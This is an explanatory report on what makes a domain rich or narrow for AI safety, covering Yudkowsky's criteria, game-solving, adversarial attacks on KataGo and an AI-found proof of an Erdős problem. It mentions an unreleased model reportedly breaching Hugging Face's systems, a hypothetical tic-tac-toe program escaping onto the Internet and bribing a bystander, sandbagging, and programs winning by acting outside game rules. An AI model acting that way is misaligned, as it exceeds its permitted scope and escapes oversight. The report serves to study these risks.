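# What makes a domain rich or narrow: proposed criteria and how well they predict unforeseen strategies

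## What does it mean to call a domain rich or narrow?

In writing on AI safety, a domain is a set of situations, the actions available in them, and the rules that determine the results of those actions. Chess is a domain, and so is the foreign exchange market. An agent is anything that chooses actions to reach a result, such as a person, a chess program or an AI model with free use of a computer. Writers in the field call a domain narrow if an observer can list or bound everything an agent could achieve in it, however strong the agent is, and rich if the observer can do neither. Much of the vocabulary comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the risks of advanced AI, who developed it in the mid-2010s on Arbital, an online encyclopaedia.

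The distinction matters in practice because AI companies manage danger by listing the capabilities they consider risky. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) commits the company to tracking three areas of capability that could lead to severe harm, called Tracked Categories. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, these are biological and chemical applications, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI counts a capability as relevant only if the danger is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and immediate or irreversible. The first two criteria are hard to apply to a danger nobody has thought of, since nobody can judge its plausibility or measure it. OpenAI also keeps a group of Research Categories for areas with weaker tests, such as autonomous replication and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance on an evaluation), but these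 also include only areas that someone has already identified.

A list of dangers works when it includes the right kind of danger. In *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, OpenAI announced that its Astra model had met the framework's Critical threshold for cybersecurity, meaning that, given suitable tools and access, Astra can find previously unknown flaws in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without a human directing each step. That triggered stronger safeguards. Nobody had to know beforehand which flaws Astra would find, because OpenAI had listed a kind of danger rather than individual break-ins.

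OpenAI's Preparedness Framework protects only against risks in the categories it lists, though. A critic noted in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that only the cybersecurity category triggers safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model's pursuit of goals its makers did not intend. If so, a model that pursued such goals by bribing people would trigger none of those safeguards. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that by August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting the framework after one of its unreleased models breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI denied that the breach was the only reason. Cybersecurity was already on the framework's list, which suggests that developers can name a category of risk without foreseeing the strategies a model might use within it.

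How much a list of possible events misses must depend partly on the domain. For tic-tac-toe, the list can include everything that can happen in a game.

### States, strategies and routes

Tic-tac-toe is a small game that illustrates all the terms. A situation, or state, is an arrangement of marks on the board. Each of the nine squares is empty or holds an X or an O, so the state space (all the situations the game can be in) has at most $3^9 = 19{,}683$ states, many of which cannot arise in a legal game. The action space (all the actions a player can take) has at most nine actions, one per square. A strategy is a rule that assigns an action to every situation.

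A route is a course of action, together with the means it relies on, that reaches a given result. One route to a win in tic-tac-toe begins with X taking a corner, O the centre, and X the opposite corner. If O then takes a third corner, X takes the last one and threatens two lines at once, and O can block only one of them. The means are legal moves and O's mistake in taking the third corner.

A strategy can be pictured as a table with a row for every state. Ginsberg argued in *Universal Planning* against building machines around such tables because, even if filling them in took no effort, their size would in general grow exponentially with the complexity of the domain. A machine facing an interesting problem therefore has to do some of its reasoning as it goes. The number of different tables grows faster still. Tic-tac-toe has 72 positions with one X and one O on the board, and each leaves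 X seven squares to choose from. Those 72 rows alone can be filled in $7^{72}$ ways, more than $10^{60}$, which is far too many to list.

Fortunately nobody needs to. Give every finished board a value for X: 1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss. Then work backwards. A state in which X is to move is worth the best value X can move to, and a state in which O is to move is worth the worst value (for X) that O can move to. Writing $T(s,a)$ for the state that follows when a player takes action $a$ in state $s$:

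$$V(s) = \max_a V(T(s,a)) \ \text{ on X's turn}, \qquad V(s) = \min_a V(T(s,a)) \ \text{ on O's turn.}$$

A computer can calculate the value of the empty tic-tac-toe board almost at once. The value is 0, which means either player can force at least a draw, so no strategy, known or unknown, beats an opponent who plays correctly. This is an absolute bound, a proof or well-tested law showing that no strategy can reach some result, however intelligent the player. Yudkowsky points out in *Cognitive uncontainability* (2015) that even a perfect tic-tac-toe player can only draw against a person who knows the basic strategies. *What is Vinge's principle?*, an explainer on the volunteer-staffed AI risk site AISafety.info, calls this a "ceiling" on how good anyone can be at the game, and a footnote adds the condition that the opponent is playing fair.

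Chess has the same structure. White has 20 legal moves at the start, the rules fit on a few pages, and the equation above applies unchanged, given the rules that stop a game from going on forever. The rules determine whether White can force a win from the opening position, but no person or machine can carry out the calculation, so the answer is unknown.

### The two-part definition

Tic-tac-toe and chess differ in what an observer can do with the rules, and Yudkowsky's definition of richness is based on that difference. A domain is rich, relative to an observer's intelligence, to the extent that two conditions hold. The search condition is that the space of possibilities is too large and irregular for the observer to search out all the best strategies. The bounds condition is that the domain's known mechanics give the observer no easy way to place an absolute bound against some event, or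 against an agent's reaching some goal of interest. The space must be irregular as well as large because an observer can cope with an enormous space if a short rule picks out the best action everywhere in it.

He also offers a spectrum from narrow to rich: logical tic-tac-toe, logical chess, logical Go, real-world tic-tac-toe, the human brain, the Internet, the real world. "Logical" here means the game as a set of rules, with no table or players. He orders the domains by judgement and gives no scores. Tic-tac-toe appears twice, and the real-world version ranks as richer than logical Go despite its much smaller board, so board size cannot explain the order.

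Richness is relative to an observer, so the same game can be rich for one person and narrow for another. Tic-tac-toe is rich for a six-year-old who has never seen the two-corner trick, because the child cannot search the game and has no proof that a cleverer player can only draw. AISafety.info allows for this in another footnote, which restricts the example to people who know optimal play, as most adults do after a few games. A person with a chess engine can also search much further than the same person alone, so the observer has to include whatever they can consult.

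AISafety.info adds a historical test, under which any domain where people keep discovering better strategies must be rich. The test can't show that a domain is narrow, because a long period without discoveries may mean either that players have found the best strategies or that they have run out of ideas, and players can't easily tell which. This is a serious problem for a safety argument that relies on a domain being narrow, because somebody has to know that it is. Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich* discusses this problem for oracles, AI systems confined to answering questions. One approach is to restrict an oracle's options so severely that its domain becomes strategically narrow from its own perspective, and the article adds that the designers must know this "well enough to proceed".

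### "And" or "or"

Yudkowsky joins his two conditions with "and", while AISafety.info joins what look like the same two conditions with "or". AISafety.info illustrates the search condition with chess and the bounds condition with geopolitics. Logical chess is the test case for whether the choice between "and" and "or" matters.

Nobody can search out the best strategies in chess, so the search condition holds. If the two conditions are joined by "or", that is enough to make chess rich. If they are joined by "and", chess must also meet the bounds condition, which the two sources word differently. AISafety.info's wording concerns which *kinds* of outcome are achievable. For logical chess this is trivial, since a game can only end in a win, a draw or a loss. One can also prove that no sequence of legal moves takes a bishop from a light square to a dark one, gives a side ten queens, or does anything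 outside the board. The bounds condition therefore fails on this wording, and chess is not rich under "and". Yudkowsky asks about "some goal of interest". A player's goal is to win, and nobody has an easy proof that a stronger player cannot win from the opening position, so the bounds condition holds and chess is rich under either connective.

Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* calls a problem rich if adding computing power yields improvements, large or small, on the current best solution. Chess is rich by this definition. A problem with one inaccessible peak in a flat landscape is not, because a stronger agent may do no better there than a human. Guessing a long random password is such a problem, provided the password is truly random and guessing is the only way in, because an almost-right guess is no better than any other wrong guess. Password guessing would count as rich if a domain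 only had to be too large to search or hard to bound, but not if it had to be both, because $n$ guesses at a key of $k$ random bits succeed with probability at most $n/2^k$.

| Case | Can an observer search out the best strategies? | Can an observer easily bound the result? | Rich under "and"? | Rich under "or"? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical tic-tac-toe | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Logical chess: what kinds of outcome are possible? | No | Yes | No | Yes |
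| Logical chess: can a stronger player win? | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Guessing a long random password | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Three unlabelled buttons on an unknown machine | Yes, read literally | No | No | Yes |
| Geopolitics | No | No | Yes | Yes |

The "and" version, with the bounds condition applied to a particular result, gives the more useful answers for chess and for the password, so "rich" has that sense from here on. It has trouble with the three-button machine, which it counts as not rich because the search space is tiny. Nobody can predict what pressing a button will do, so it seems wrong not to call the machine rich. A defender could fairly reply that an observer who cannot tell which button is best has not really searched for the best strategy, but this stretches "too large and irregular" beyond its plain meaning.

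Whether a domain is rich or narrow depends on which result we ask about. Logical chess is rich with respect to who wins, but narrow with respect to everything else in the world. A safety case for a chess program only needs the domain to be narrow with respect to the rest of the world.

### Unpredictable moves, predictable results

The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge met the same difficulty in writing fiction. He wanted to write about the first human with amplified intelligence. When he tried something similar, the editor John Campbell sent it back with a letter that began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." A character cannot be much cleverer than the author, because the author has to work out what the character does.

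Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* states that in domains too complicated for perfect play, less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones. Suppose a spectator could always predict the next move of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov. The spectator could then make those moves at another board and play as well as Deep Blue. Spectators do not play that well, so they cannot always predict its moves.

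A reader of that page objected that a person could work through all of Deep Blue's calculations on paper and so predict every move, but granted that this would take an unfeasible amount of time. That concession more or less answers the objection, because Vinge's Principle, like the search condition, concerns observers with limited time and no machine to help them. Someone with a second copy of the program can easily predict its moves.

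A spectator can, however, predict the result. *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a web page that accompanies Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, illustrates this with Stockfish 17, a chess engine far stronger than any human. It is hard to guess the engine's next move but easy to guess who will win the match. This looks paradoxical, since the moves determine the result.

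Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* uses a thought experiment to explain the paradox. On each turn, a spectator assigns a probability to each of Deep Blue's legal moves. If there are 20 legal moves and the spectator has no reason to favour any of them, assigning 5 per cent to each is well calibrated. A second player, RandomBlue, chooses its moves at random according to the spectator's probabilities. On any given turn, the spectator therefore assigns the same probabilities to both players' moves, yet expects to lose to Deep Blue but not to RandomBlue.

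If RandomBlue makes a move that the spectator thought unlikely, its random draw has probably landed on a bad move, and the spectator expects to win sooner. If Deep Blue makes the same move, the spectator should expect to lose sooner, because Deep Blue chose it over every alternative, so it must have some merit the spectator missed. Forecasting the result therefore depends on knowing how the player chooses, which a list of move probabilities leaves out. A person with unlimited computing power could forecast the result from the probabilities alone by following every line of play to its end.

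A forecast that an agent will reach its goal is of little help to anyone listing possible dangers. It requires knowing the agent's goal, as we do with a chess engine, and it doesn't predict the side effects of pursuing that goal. Being sure that Stockfish will win doesn't help anyone guess which pieces will be left on the board. That doesn't matter in chess, but in other domains the side effects may be exactly what the list was meant to cover.

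Yudkowsky calls an agent cognitively uncontainable in a domain, relative to some observer, when the observer cannot hold all of the agent's possible strategies in mind and cannot make sharp predictions about what it can and cannot do. His example is a novice facing a top chess program. The program is uncontainable on the board, because the novice cannot imagine everything it might play, but it is easy to contain in the wider world, because the novice knows it will not reach out and knock over the board.

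Yudkowsky distinguishes being uncontainable from being smarter. A perfect tic-tac-toe player may be vastly more intelligent than its opponent and still be containable, because Vinge's Principle no longer applies once the observer knows optimal play. A program that is less intelligent than a person overall can still produce strategies nobody expected if it searches a part of a rich domain that people find hard to explore. He thinks most anecdotes about algorithms doing surprising things fit this second pattern. If he is right, researchers can use weak systems to gather evidence about which domains allow unforeseen strategies, without waiting for a superhuman agent.

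### Three kinds of unlisted route

A list can miss a route for different reasons, and a criterion that predicts one kind of miss may be useless for predicting another. The categories below are this report's own, although Yudkowsky had already distinguished unrecognisable misses under another name.

An *unforeseen move* is an unlisted route that uses known means to reach a known kind of result. For example, someone who failed to list a new plan in a well-studied chess opening already knew the pieces, the rules and the idea of checkmate, and lacked only the time or skill to combine them.

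An *out-of-model route* uses means absent from the list-maker's model. Yudkowsky imagines a tic-tac-toe program that modulates its transistors to form a radio, escapes onto the Internet and offers a bystander twenty thousand dollars to punch its opponent in the face. The proof that tic-tac-toe is a draw is still sound, but it covers only the formal game, and the mistake is to assume that it also covers everything the program could do in the physical world.

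An *unrecognisable route* is one that the observer would not expect to work even after seeing it in full, because it relies on facts the observer lacks. Yudkowsky calls an agent with such routes strongly uncontainable, and gives the example of someone in the 11th century looking at a sketch of an air conditioner. Arbital connects this condition to not knowing all the rules of a domain, and adds that the observer may be unable to put any low upper bound on the agent's success. Its example is people in the 10th century trying to set a limit on 20th-century technology from their own understanding of the world. They would have missed most of the inventions and had no sound basis for choosing a limit.

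Each case has a different remedy. More thought or a faster computer turns up unforeseen moves, but not out-of-model routes, because the search stays inside the wrong model. Finding those takes a wider model. Neither remedy reveals an unrecognisable route until somebody learns the missing facts. The difference matters most in practice when people review an agent's plans before it acts. A reviewer who reads "pay a bystander to punch the opponent" will see at once that it might work and will stop it, even though nobody had listed it, but one in the position of the 11th-century householder would see a harmless drawing and have no reason to stop it.

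Some routes fit two of the descriptions. The air conditioner was both outside 11th-century people's model of the world and beyond their understanding. Such a route counts here as unrecognisable, because the observer's ignorance would let it pass a review.

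## Does a larger state and action space make a domain rich?

The most obvious criterion is size. Somebody has to write the list of what an agent might do, and a large enough domain defeats anyone who tries. Suppose a domain has $|S|$ states and the agent can take any of $|A|$ actions in each. A strategy picks one action for each state, so the number of possible strategies is

$$|A|^{|S|}.$$

A domain with ten states and three actions per state has $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ strategies, which a person checking one per second would finish in about 16 hours. With twenty states, there are about 3.5 billion strategies, and checking them would take 110 years. Doubling the number of states squares the number of strategies, so a faster computer can handle only a few more states. Any domain of practical concern has far more than twenty states, so nobody can check every strategy, and a stronger agent may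 find a good one that nobody checked.

The arithmetic is right, but one bound can cover billions of strategies, as the tic-tac-toe calculation did. The size criterion therefore also needs evidence that larger domains are harder to bound. Board games are a good place to look because researchers have estimated their sizes and solved some of them.

### Counting positions and games

Victor Allis's doctoral thesis, *Searching for Solutions in Games and Artificial Intelligence* (1994), uses two measures of a game's complexity. One is state-space complexity, the number of legal positions that players can reach from the start. Tic-tac-toe has 19,683 arrangements of marks, but only 6,046 are possible when players take turns, and only 5,478 when play also stops once someone completes a line.

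Game-tree complexity is the number of lines of play in a search that tries every move and goes just deep enough to determine the game's result. Allis estimates it for large games as $b^d$, where $b$ is the average number of legal moves and $d$ is the average length of a game, counting each player's moves separately. Chess has about 35 legal moves per turn and lasts about 80 turns, which gives $35^{80} \approx 10^{123}$. The tree can be much larger than the state space because players can reach the same position by many orders of moves.

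| Game | Positions | Game tree | Result of perfect play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 5,478 | about 360,000 | Draw |
| Nine men's morris | $10^{10}$ | at least $10^{50}$ | Draw (1993) |
| Checkers | $10^{18}$ | $10^{31}$ | Draw (2007) |
| Qubic (4×4×4 tic-tac-toe) | up to $10^{30}$ | $10^{34}$ | First player wins (1980) |
| Go-moku (five in a row, 15×15 board) | up to $10^{105}$ | $10^{70}$ | First player wins (1992) |
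| Chess | about $10^{50}$ | $10^{123}$ | Unknown |
| Go | up to $10^{172}$ | $10^{360}$ | Unknown |

The number of positions is a poor guide to which games people have solved. Go-moku may have $10^{55}$ times as many positions as chess, yet Allis solved it in 1992, at a time when he thought checking every position was feasible only for games with up to about $10^{11}$ positions.

He managed it because go-moku players can make threats that leave the opponent almost no choice. His program first checks whether Black could win by a sequence of threats if White passed. If so, the only White moves worth examining are those that interfere with that sequence. In one position from the thesis, this leaves 35 squares, and repeating the check cuts them to 19. The program considers at most ten moves for Black in each position, since a proof that Black wins needs only one good move there. The proof contains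 138,790 positions.

Allis's program had almost 20,000 lines of code, so he wrote a separate checker for the finished proof. The checker found missing pieces and an error in one component, which he fixed before calling the game solved. Bounds that come from large computations need this kind of checking to be reliable.

Checkers required a different method. Each capture removes a piece, which reduces the number of possible positions. A computer can work backwards from finished games, using the same rule that solved tic-tac-toe, and store the result of every position with only a few pieces left. By 1994 the checkers program Chinook had such a database for all positions with seven pieces or fewer. Allis thought that a search forward from the opening might one day reach positions in these databases and solve the game.

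In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer, who had led the work on Chinook, and his colleagues announced that they had solved checkers, using databases that covered every position of ten pieces or fewer. The forward search didn't have to follow every line of play, because proving that Black can at least draw takes only one adequate Black move in each position and an answer to every White reply. The same argument with the colours swapped shows that White can at least draw. Allis notes that a well-ordered search examines roughly the square root of the number of endpoints in the tree, so the number for checkers is closer to $10^{15}$ than to $10^{31}$. Cowling and colleagues, in a paper from a 2012 seminar on AI in games, still place solving checkers among the largest computational problems.

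The checkers proof shows that no player, however intelligent, can force a win from the opening position against someone who follows it. A stronger player can still beat a person who has never seen the proof, perhaps with a plan that person had not imagined.

The size criterion fits the games in the table better if size means the game tree rather than the number of positions. Every solved game in the table has a tree of $10^{70}$ or less, and the trees of chess and Go are much larger. But seven games is a small sample, and a person can solve a much larger game with pencil and paper.

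### Nim and the Rubik's cube

In Nim, two players take turns removing counters from heaps. A player may take any number from one heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. To find out who is winning, write the heap sizes in binary and add up each column without carrying, so that an even number of ones gives 0 and an odd number gives 1. For heaps of 3, 4 and 5:

| Heap | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|
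| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Sum without carrying | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The sum is binary 010, or 2. A player wins by always leaving a sum of zero. Only the heap of 3 has a one in the twos column, and cutting it to 1 (binary 001) makes every column even. If the opponent then cuts the 5 to 2, the heaps are 1, 4 and 2, the sum is 7, and the right reply is to cut the 4 to 3.

The rule always works because each move changes exactly one heap. If the sum is zero, changing any digit of one heap makes some column odd, so the opponent cannot leave zero again. If the sum isn't zero, some heap has a one in the leftmost odd column. Flipping that heap's digits in every odd column makes the sum zero. This is a legal move because the leftmost flipped digit goes from one to zero, which makes the heap smaller. An empty table has a sum of zero, so the player who keeps leaving zero takes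 the last counter.

The same calculation settles heaps of any size. If two heaps hold a billion objects each and a third holds seven, the two equal heaps cancel and the winning move is to take all seven. That game has about $8 \times 10^{18}$ positions, more than Allis's figure for checkers. Fifty heaps of a billion have about $10^{450}$ positions, far more than Go has, but the sum needs only fifty rows of thirty binary digits. An observer who knows the rule can say exactly what any opponent could achieve, however intelligent.

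The Rubik's cube is also large and easy to bound. Its 8 corner pieces can trade places and each can sit in three orientations, while its 12 edge pieces can trade places and each can sit in two. The mechanism allows a twelfth of those combinations, which leaves

$$\frac{8! \cdot 3^8 \cdot 12! \cdot 2^{12}}{12} \approx 4.3 \times 10^{19}$$

positions. In 2010 Tomas Rokicki and colleagues completed a computer proof that none of them is more than 20 moves from solved, counting any turn of one face as a move. Hobbyists solve the cube with a handful of memorised sequences and take many more moves than that. A superhuman solver would make turns that a hobbyist could not predict, but it could only save moves. So long as it does nothing but turn the faces, it cannot surprise anyone with where it ends up.

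### Irregularity

Nim and the cube are large but regular, meaning that a short rule leads to good play from every position. A game is irregular to the extent that no such rule exists and a player has to work out many positions separately. Yudkowsky's search condition needs both size and irregularity. Large Nim is narrow because it is regular, and tic-tac-toe would be narrow even if it had no pattern, because it is so small. Checkers seems irregular, but it was just small enough to solve with years of computing. Without irregularity, a game's size is a poor guide to how much work good play takes.

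A game with short rules may have no short rule for playing it well, and some tiny rule sets produce behaviour that nobody can predict. When chess, checkers or Go (under Japanese rules) is generalised to boards of any size, deciding who wins from a given position is EXPTIME-complete. This means that no method can do it for every position in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the board's size. The Nim rule takes time proportional to the number of heaps, so no rule that fast exists for chess on all boards. These results do not apply to one fixed board, because a finite game has a finite table of answers. They leave open whether ordinary 8×8 chess has a simple pattern.

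Irregularity is hard to use as a test because an observer who doesn't know a short rule can't easily tell whether none exists or whether one exists but is hidden. Nim must have looked irregular to anyone who played it before Charles Bouton published the rule for winning in 1901.

Zhou and Riis (2022) found in *Impartial Games* that learning programs, too, can fail to discover a short rule. They trained a program in the style of AlphaZero, which reached superhuman strength at chess and Go by playing against itself. Such programs combine a search with a neural network that suggests moves and estimates who is winning. In Nim with five heaps, which has 3,840 positions, the network learned to tell winning positions from losing ones about 90 per cent of the time. With seven heaps and 645,120 positions, its estimates were barely better than chance and its suggested moves were close to random.

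Zhou and Riis attribute the failure to the difficulty neural networks have with parity, which is whether a number of ones is odd or even. If you cover one small part of a Nim position, the rest doesn't show who is winning, whereas half a chessboard usually gives some idea. A half-trained network therefore gets little useful feedback. Their program was small and searched only 50 to 100 lines before each move, so a larger system might do better. Still, the method failed on a game with 645,120 positions and succeeds at chess, which has $10^{50}$, the opposite of what the size criterion predicts.

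### Can skill levels measure irregularity?

Game designers use "depth" as a rough measure of something close to irregularity. A deep game supports many levels of skill, because there is always more to learn. *Game Complexity vs Strategic Depth* (Stephenson, Perez-Liebana and colleagues, 2019) reports that Lantz and colleagues proposed that depth is an objective, measurable property, and that a deep game keeps producing challenging problems after many hours of play.

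One measure of a game's depth is the length of the longest chain of players in which each beats the next about 60 per cent of the time. The forum post *Fixing the arbitrariness of game depth* gives the figure for chess as about double that for checkers, then shows that the measure is easy to inflate. If a match consists of ten games of chess and whoever wins more games wins the match, a small edge in one game becomes a larger edge over ten. The chain gets longer, though nobody has to know anything new about chess.

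Luck has the opposite effect. Suppose a three-sided coin decides the result outright on two of its sides, one for each player, and the players only sit down to chess on the third. To win 60 per cent of the time overall, a player now has to win 80 per cent of the chess games:

$$\tfrac{1}{3} + \tfrac{1}{3} \times 0.8 = 0.6.$$

The chain gets shorter, and the chess is still the same.

The post's author suggests measuring the gap between the worst and best players in units of effort, where one unit is the typical difference between a player's half-hearted and best performances. This deals with luck and repeated games, but not with a reader's objection that, under the chain measure, the deepest game might be comparing heights, which has about seven billion levels but involves no strategy. The author conceded the point.

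A more promising idea in the same post is to plot a program's rating against the computation it uses. In a deeper game, the curve should take longer to flatten. Researchers can run this test, which is close to Arbital's test of whether extra computing power keeps improving the best solution. But a flat curve can mean either that the program has nearly mastered the game or that it has stopped improving well short of that. In the seven-heap Nim experiment, the program's rating stopped rising after about 420 rounds of training, although it had learned almost none of the winning rule, which fits in a paragraph.

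Stephenson and colleagues object that depth is mostly relative to the player, so a game that is deep for one player may be shallow for another. This is true of Nim, which becomes trivial once you learn the nim-sum. The objection matters less for judging safety, because richness was already relative to an observer. But it does mean that a depth score from human tournaments measures what humans find hard and is only weak evidence of what a stronger player could find.

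### New plans in chess and Go

Chess and Go are both large and, as far as anyone knows, irregular. If the refined criterion works, stronger players should keep finding plans in them that experts had missed.

Allis reported in 1994 that the best Go programs played like weak club players and that a beginner could overtake them after a few hundred games. According to the textbook *Learning to Play*, GNU Go later reached a medium amateur level using hand-written rules of thumb. Programs such as MoGo and Crazy Stone, which judged a move by sampling possible continuations, reached a strong amateur level. AlphaGo added neural networks to the sampling and surpassed every human player.

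AlphaGo's best-known surprise was its 37th move in the second game against the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. It placed a stone on the fifth line, which professional commentators at first thought was a mistake. DeepMind, which built AlphaGo, said the program's model of human play put the chance of a human playing the move at about one in ten thousand. Go programs also led professionals to invade corners early in the game at a point their teachers had told them to avoid. Experts knew these unforeseen moves were legal but wrongly thought they were bad.

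In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tested whether humans can understand such moves in chess after seeing them. They extracted concepts from inside AlphaZero that seemed to go beyond existing human knowledge, found positions that illustrated each one, and gave the positions to four top grandmasters. All four got better at solving them after studying AlphaZero's choices.

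Four players is a small sample, and the researchers deliberately kept concepts that they could teach to another program, so we can't tell from the study how much of AlphaZero's knowledge nobody could teach. The study does show that experts can recognise at least some of the unlisted plans in chess once they have seen them, so a review by good players would have some value.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) found an attack that strong Go players and programs had overlooked. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, they trained programs, called adversaries, solely to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. An adversary could only place stones or pass, like any player. During training, it could use a copy of KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, but it learned only from its own moves, so that it would look for weaknesses instead of imitating KataGo.

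Their first adversary beat KataGo in 99.9 per cent of games when KataGo played without searching ahead. It exploited a scoring rule by getting KataGo to pass too early. The researchers then barred KataGo from passing until passing could no longer affect the result, and the adversary lost its next 1,000 games.

Training against the patched program produced a different attack. The new adversary coaxes KataGo into building a large ring of connected stones, surrounds it and captures the whole group. KataGo's own estimate of its winning chances usually stays above 99 per cent until a move or so before the capture. More searching helped KataGo but did not save it:

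| KataGo's search per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1,048 |
| 4,096 positions (already superhuman) | 97% | 1,000 |
| 1 million positions | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million positions | 72% | 50 |

The first row is for the patched version of KataGo, and the other rows are for the ordinary version. At 10 million positions, KataGo takes more than an hour per move on good consumer hardware.

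The adversary took less than 14 per cent of the computation that went into KataGo, and it plays Go so badly that it loses to amateurs. This is a clear example of Yudkowsky's point that a program needn't be smarter than its observer to find something the observer missed. KataGo had been public since 2019 and many professionals had studied with it, yet Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had used the weakness before. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert among them, learned the plan by reading the adversary's games. Playing without a computer's help, he won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. He also won after giving it nine free stones, a handicap that would let a human professional beat practically anyone.

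These results also show that players can't always be ranked on a single scale of skill. The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats amateurs, and amateurs beat the adversary. A chain in which each player beats the next could repeat this cycle forever, so the 60 per cent measure would give Go infinite depth unless each player also had to beat everyone below them in the chain. Zhou and Riis distinguish a champion, who gets the best result from the normal starting position, often by steering into familiar positions, from an expert, who finds the best move in every legal position. KataGo is much closer to a champion, and an opponent who plays unusual moves can lead it into unfamiliar positions.

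Since December 2022, KataGo's developers have tried to teach it about rings by starting 0.08 per cent of its training games from positions in which the attack is already under way. The original adversary soon went from winning nearly every game to winning almost none. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the improved KataGo. After that, the adversary won 47 per cent of games against the version that searches 4,096 positions and 17.5 per cent against one that searches 100,000. It still used a ring, but a slightly different one.

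*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that a new adversary won 65 per cent of games against a later version of KataGo, which again searched 4,096 positions. In February 2024 KataGo's developer added examples of that attack to the training, along with examples of an unrelated attack in which KataGo gives away two stones. Another adversary, which builds a larger and more oblong ring, then won 56 per cent of games against the resulting network, even when KataGo searched 65,536 positions.

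KataGo's developer was in effect keeping a list of attacks, and each addition protected the program against attacks already found but much less against variations on them. Beating KataGo has become harder. Wang and colleagues found that each percentage point of the adversary's win rate took more computation after the first defence than before it, so with enough training the attacks may take too much computation to find. The adversaries in all these games made only legal moves, whereas some chess programs have won by acting outside the rules of the game.

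## If the rules are fully known, can a stronger agent still surprise us?

KataGo's developers and the professionals who trained with it knew every rule of Go, and they still missed the ring attack. This counts against the second proposed criterion, under which a domain is narrow when people know all its rules. Rules limit what can happen in a game, but a person can know them without knowing everything that follows from them. The rules of chess determine every possible game, but as the web page that accompanies *If Anyone Builds It* points out, not even Stockfish has worked out all their consequences.

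Mathematics is a harder test of the criterion than any board game. Its rules of proof are explicit enough for a computer to apply. In Lean, a programming language for writing proofs, a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the axioms. The benchmark *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) treats a proof that passes this check as definitive. Specialists have also spent decades on the well-known open problems and published what they tried, so we can tell whether they had already thought of a new method.

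### Erdős problem 1196

Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician, left behind hundreds of unsolved problems, which Thomas Bloom collects on a website. Number 1196 dates from 1966 and concerns primitive sets, which are sets of whole numbers in which no member divides another. The set {6, 10, 15} is primitive, but {6, 10, 30} is not, because 6 divides 30. Erdős gave each primitive set $A$ a score, using natural logarithms:

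$$f(A) = \sum_{n \in A} \frac{1}{n \log n}.$$

The set {6, 10, 15} scores about 0.16. The set of all prime numbers scores about 1.64, and Jared Lichtman proved in his doctoral thesis that no primitive set scores higher. Problem 1196 is about sets whose members are all large. Erdős, András Sárközy and Endre Szemerédi conjectured that if every member is at least $x$, the score can exceed 1 only by an amount that shrinks to nothing as $x$ grows. Lichtman had brought the limit down to about 1.399 but could not lower it further.

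In April 2026, Liam Price, a 23-year-old with no advanced training in mathematics, gave the problem to OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro in a single prompt, and the model produced a proof. Price did not know the problem's history, according to Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem*.

Specialists had long relied, mostly implicitly, on a process that repeatedly divides a number by its largest prime factor, taking 12 to 4, then 2, then 1. The new argument amounts to picking the divisor at random. If $q$ is a power of a prime $p$ and divides $n$, the new process divides $n$ by $q$ with probability $\log p / \log n$. From 12, it divides by 3 with probability $\log 3/\log 12 \approx 0.44$, and by 2 or 4 with probability $\log 2/\log 12 \approx 0.28$ each. These probabilities sum to 1 because $3 \times 2 \times 2 = 12$.

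Either process can be run in reverse, from 1 upwards, to generate a random sequence in which each number divides the next. Such a sequence can contain at most one member of a primitive set, so the probabilities of its passing through each member add up to at most 1. In the old process, the probability of passing through $n$ can be lower than $1/(n \log n)$ by a factor of about 1.78, so the argument only shows that the score is at most about 1.78. Further work had reduced this bound to 1.399. In the new process, the probability is almost exactly $1/(n \log n)$ when $n$ is large, so the score can be at most slightly more than 1, as the conjecture claimed.

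This is a tidied version of the model's raw proof, which Lichtman told Scientific American was "quite poor" and took an expert to understand. He, Price and six others developed the idea in *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains* (Alexeev, Barreto et al., 2026). They write that researchers seem to have overlooked the method since Erdős's first paper on the subject in 1935. The random process is named after the von Mangoldt function, which students of analytic number theory learn. One of the eight authors, Terence Tao of the University of California, Los Angeles, said that everyone who had worked on the problem began with the same standard moves and "collectively made a slight wrong turn at move one", and that the problem was perhaps easier than people had expected.

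A similar unassisted run of GPT-5.4 Pro solved a second 1966 conjecture, problem 1217. With varying amounts of human help, the method also settled a revised version of a conjecture by William Banks and Greg Martin and gave a shorter proof of Lichtman's thesis result. So the specialists had missed a general technique, not just one trick. It was still an unforeseen move in the sense used here, because it used standard tools to prove a published conjecture. Experts recognised it once they had read it carefully.

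### Who checked the proofs

The paper's eight authors rewrote and reviewed the proofs themselves. They include Tao and Lichtman, who held the previous record, so the reviewers were highly qualified but not independent. Versions of the proofs in Lean provide independent support. Math Inc. used its AI system Gauss to translate the proof of problem 1196 into Lean, and Alexeev used OpenAI's Codex to translate the thesis result. *LeanMarathon* (2026) reports that another AI system separately translated the proofs for 1196, 1217 and the thesis result without leaving gaps.

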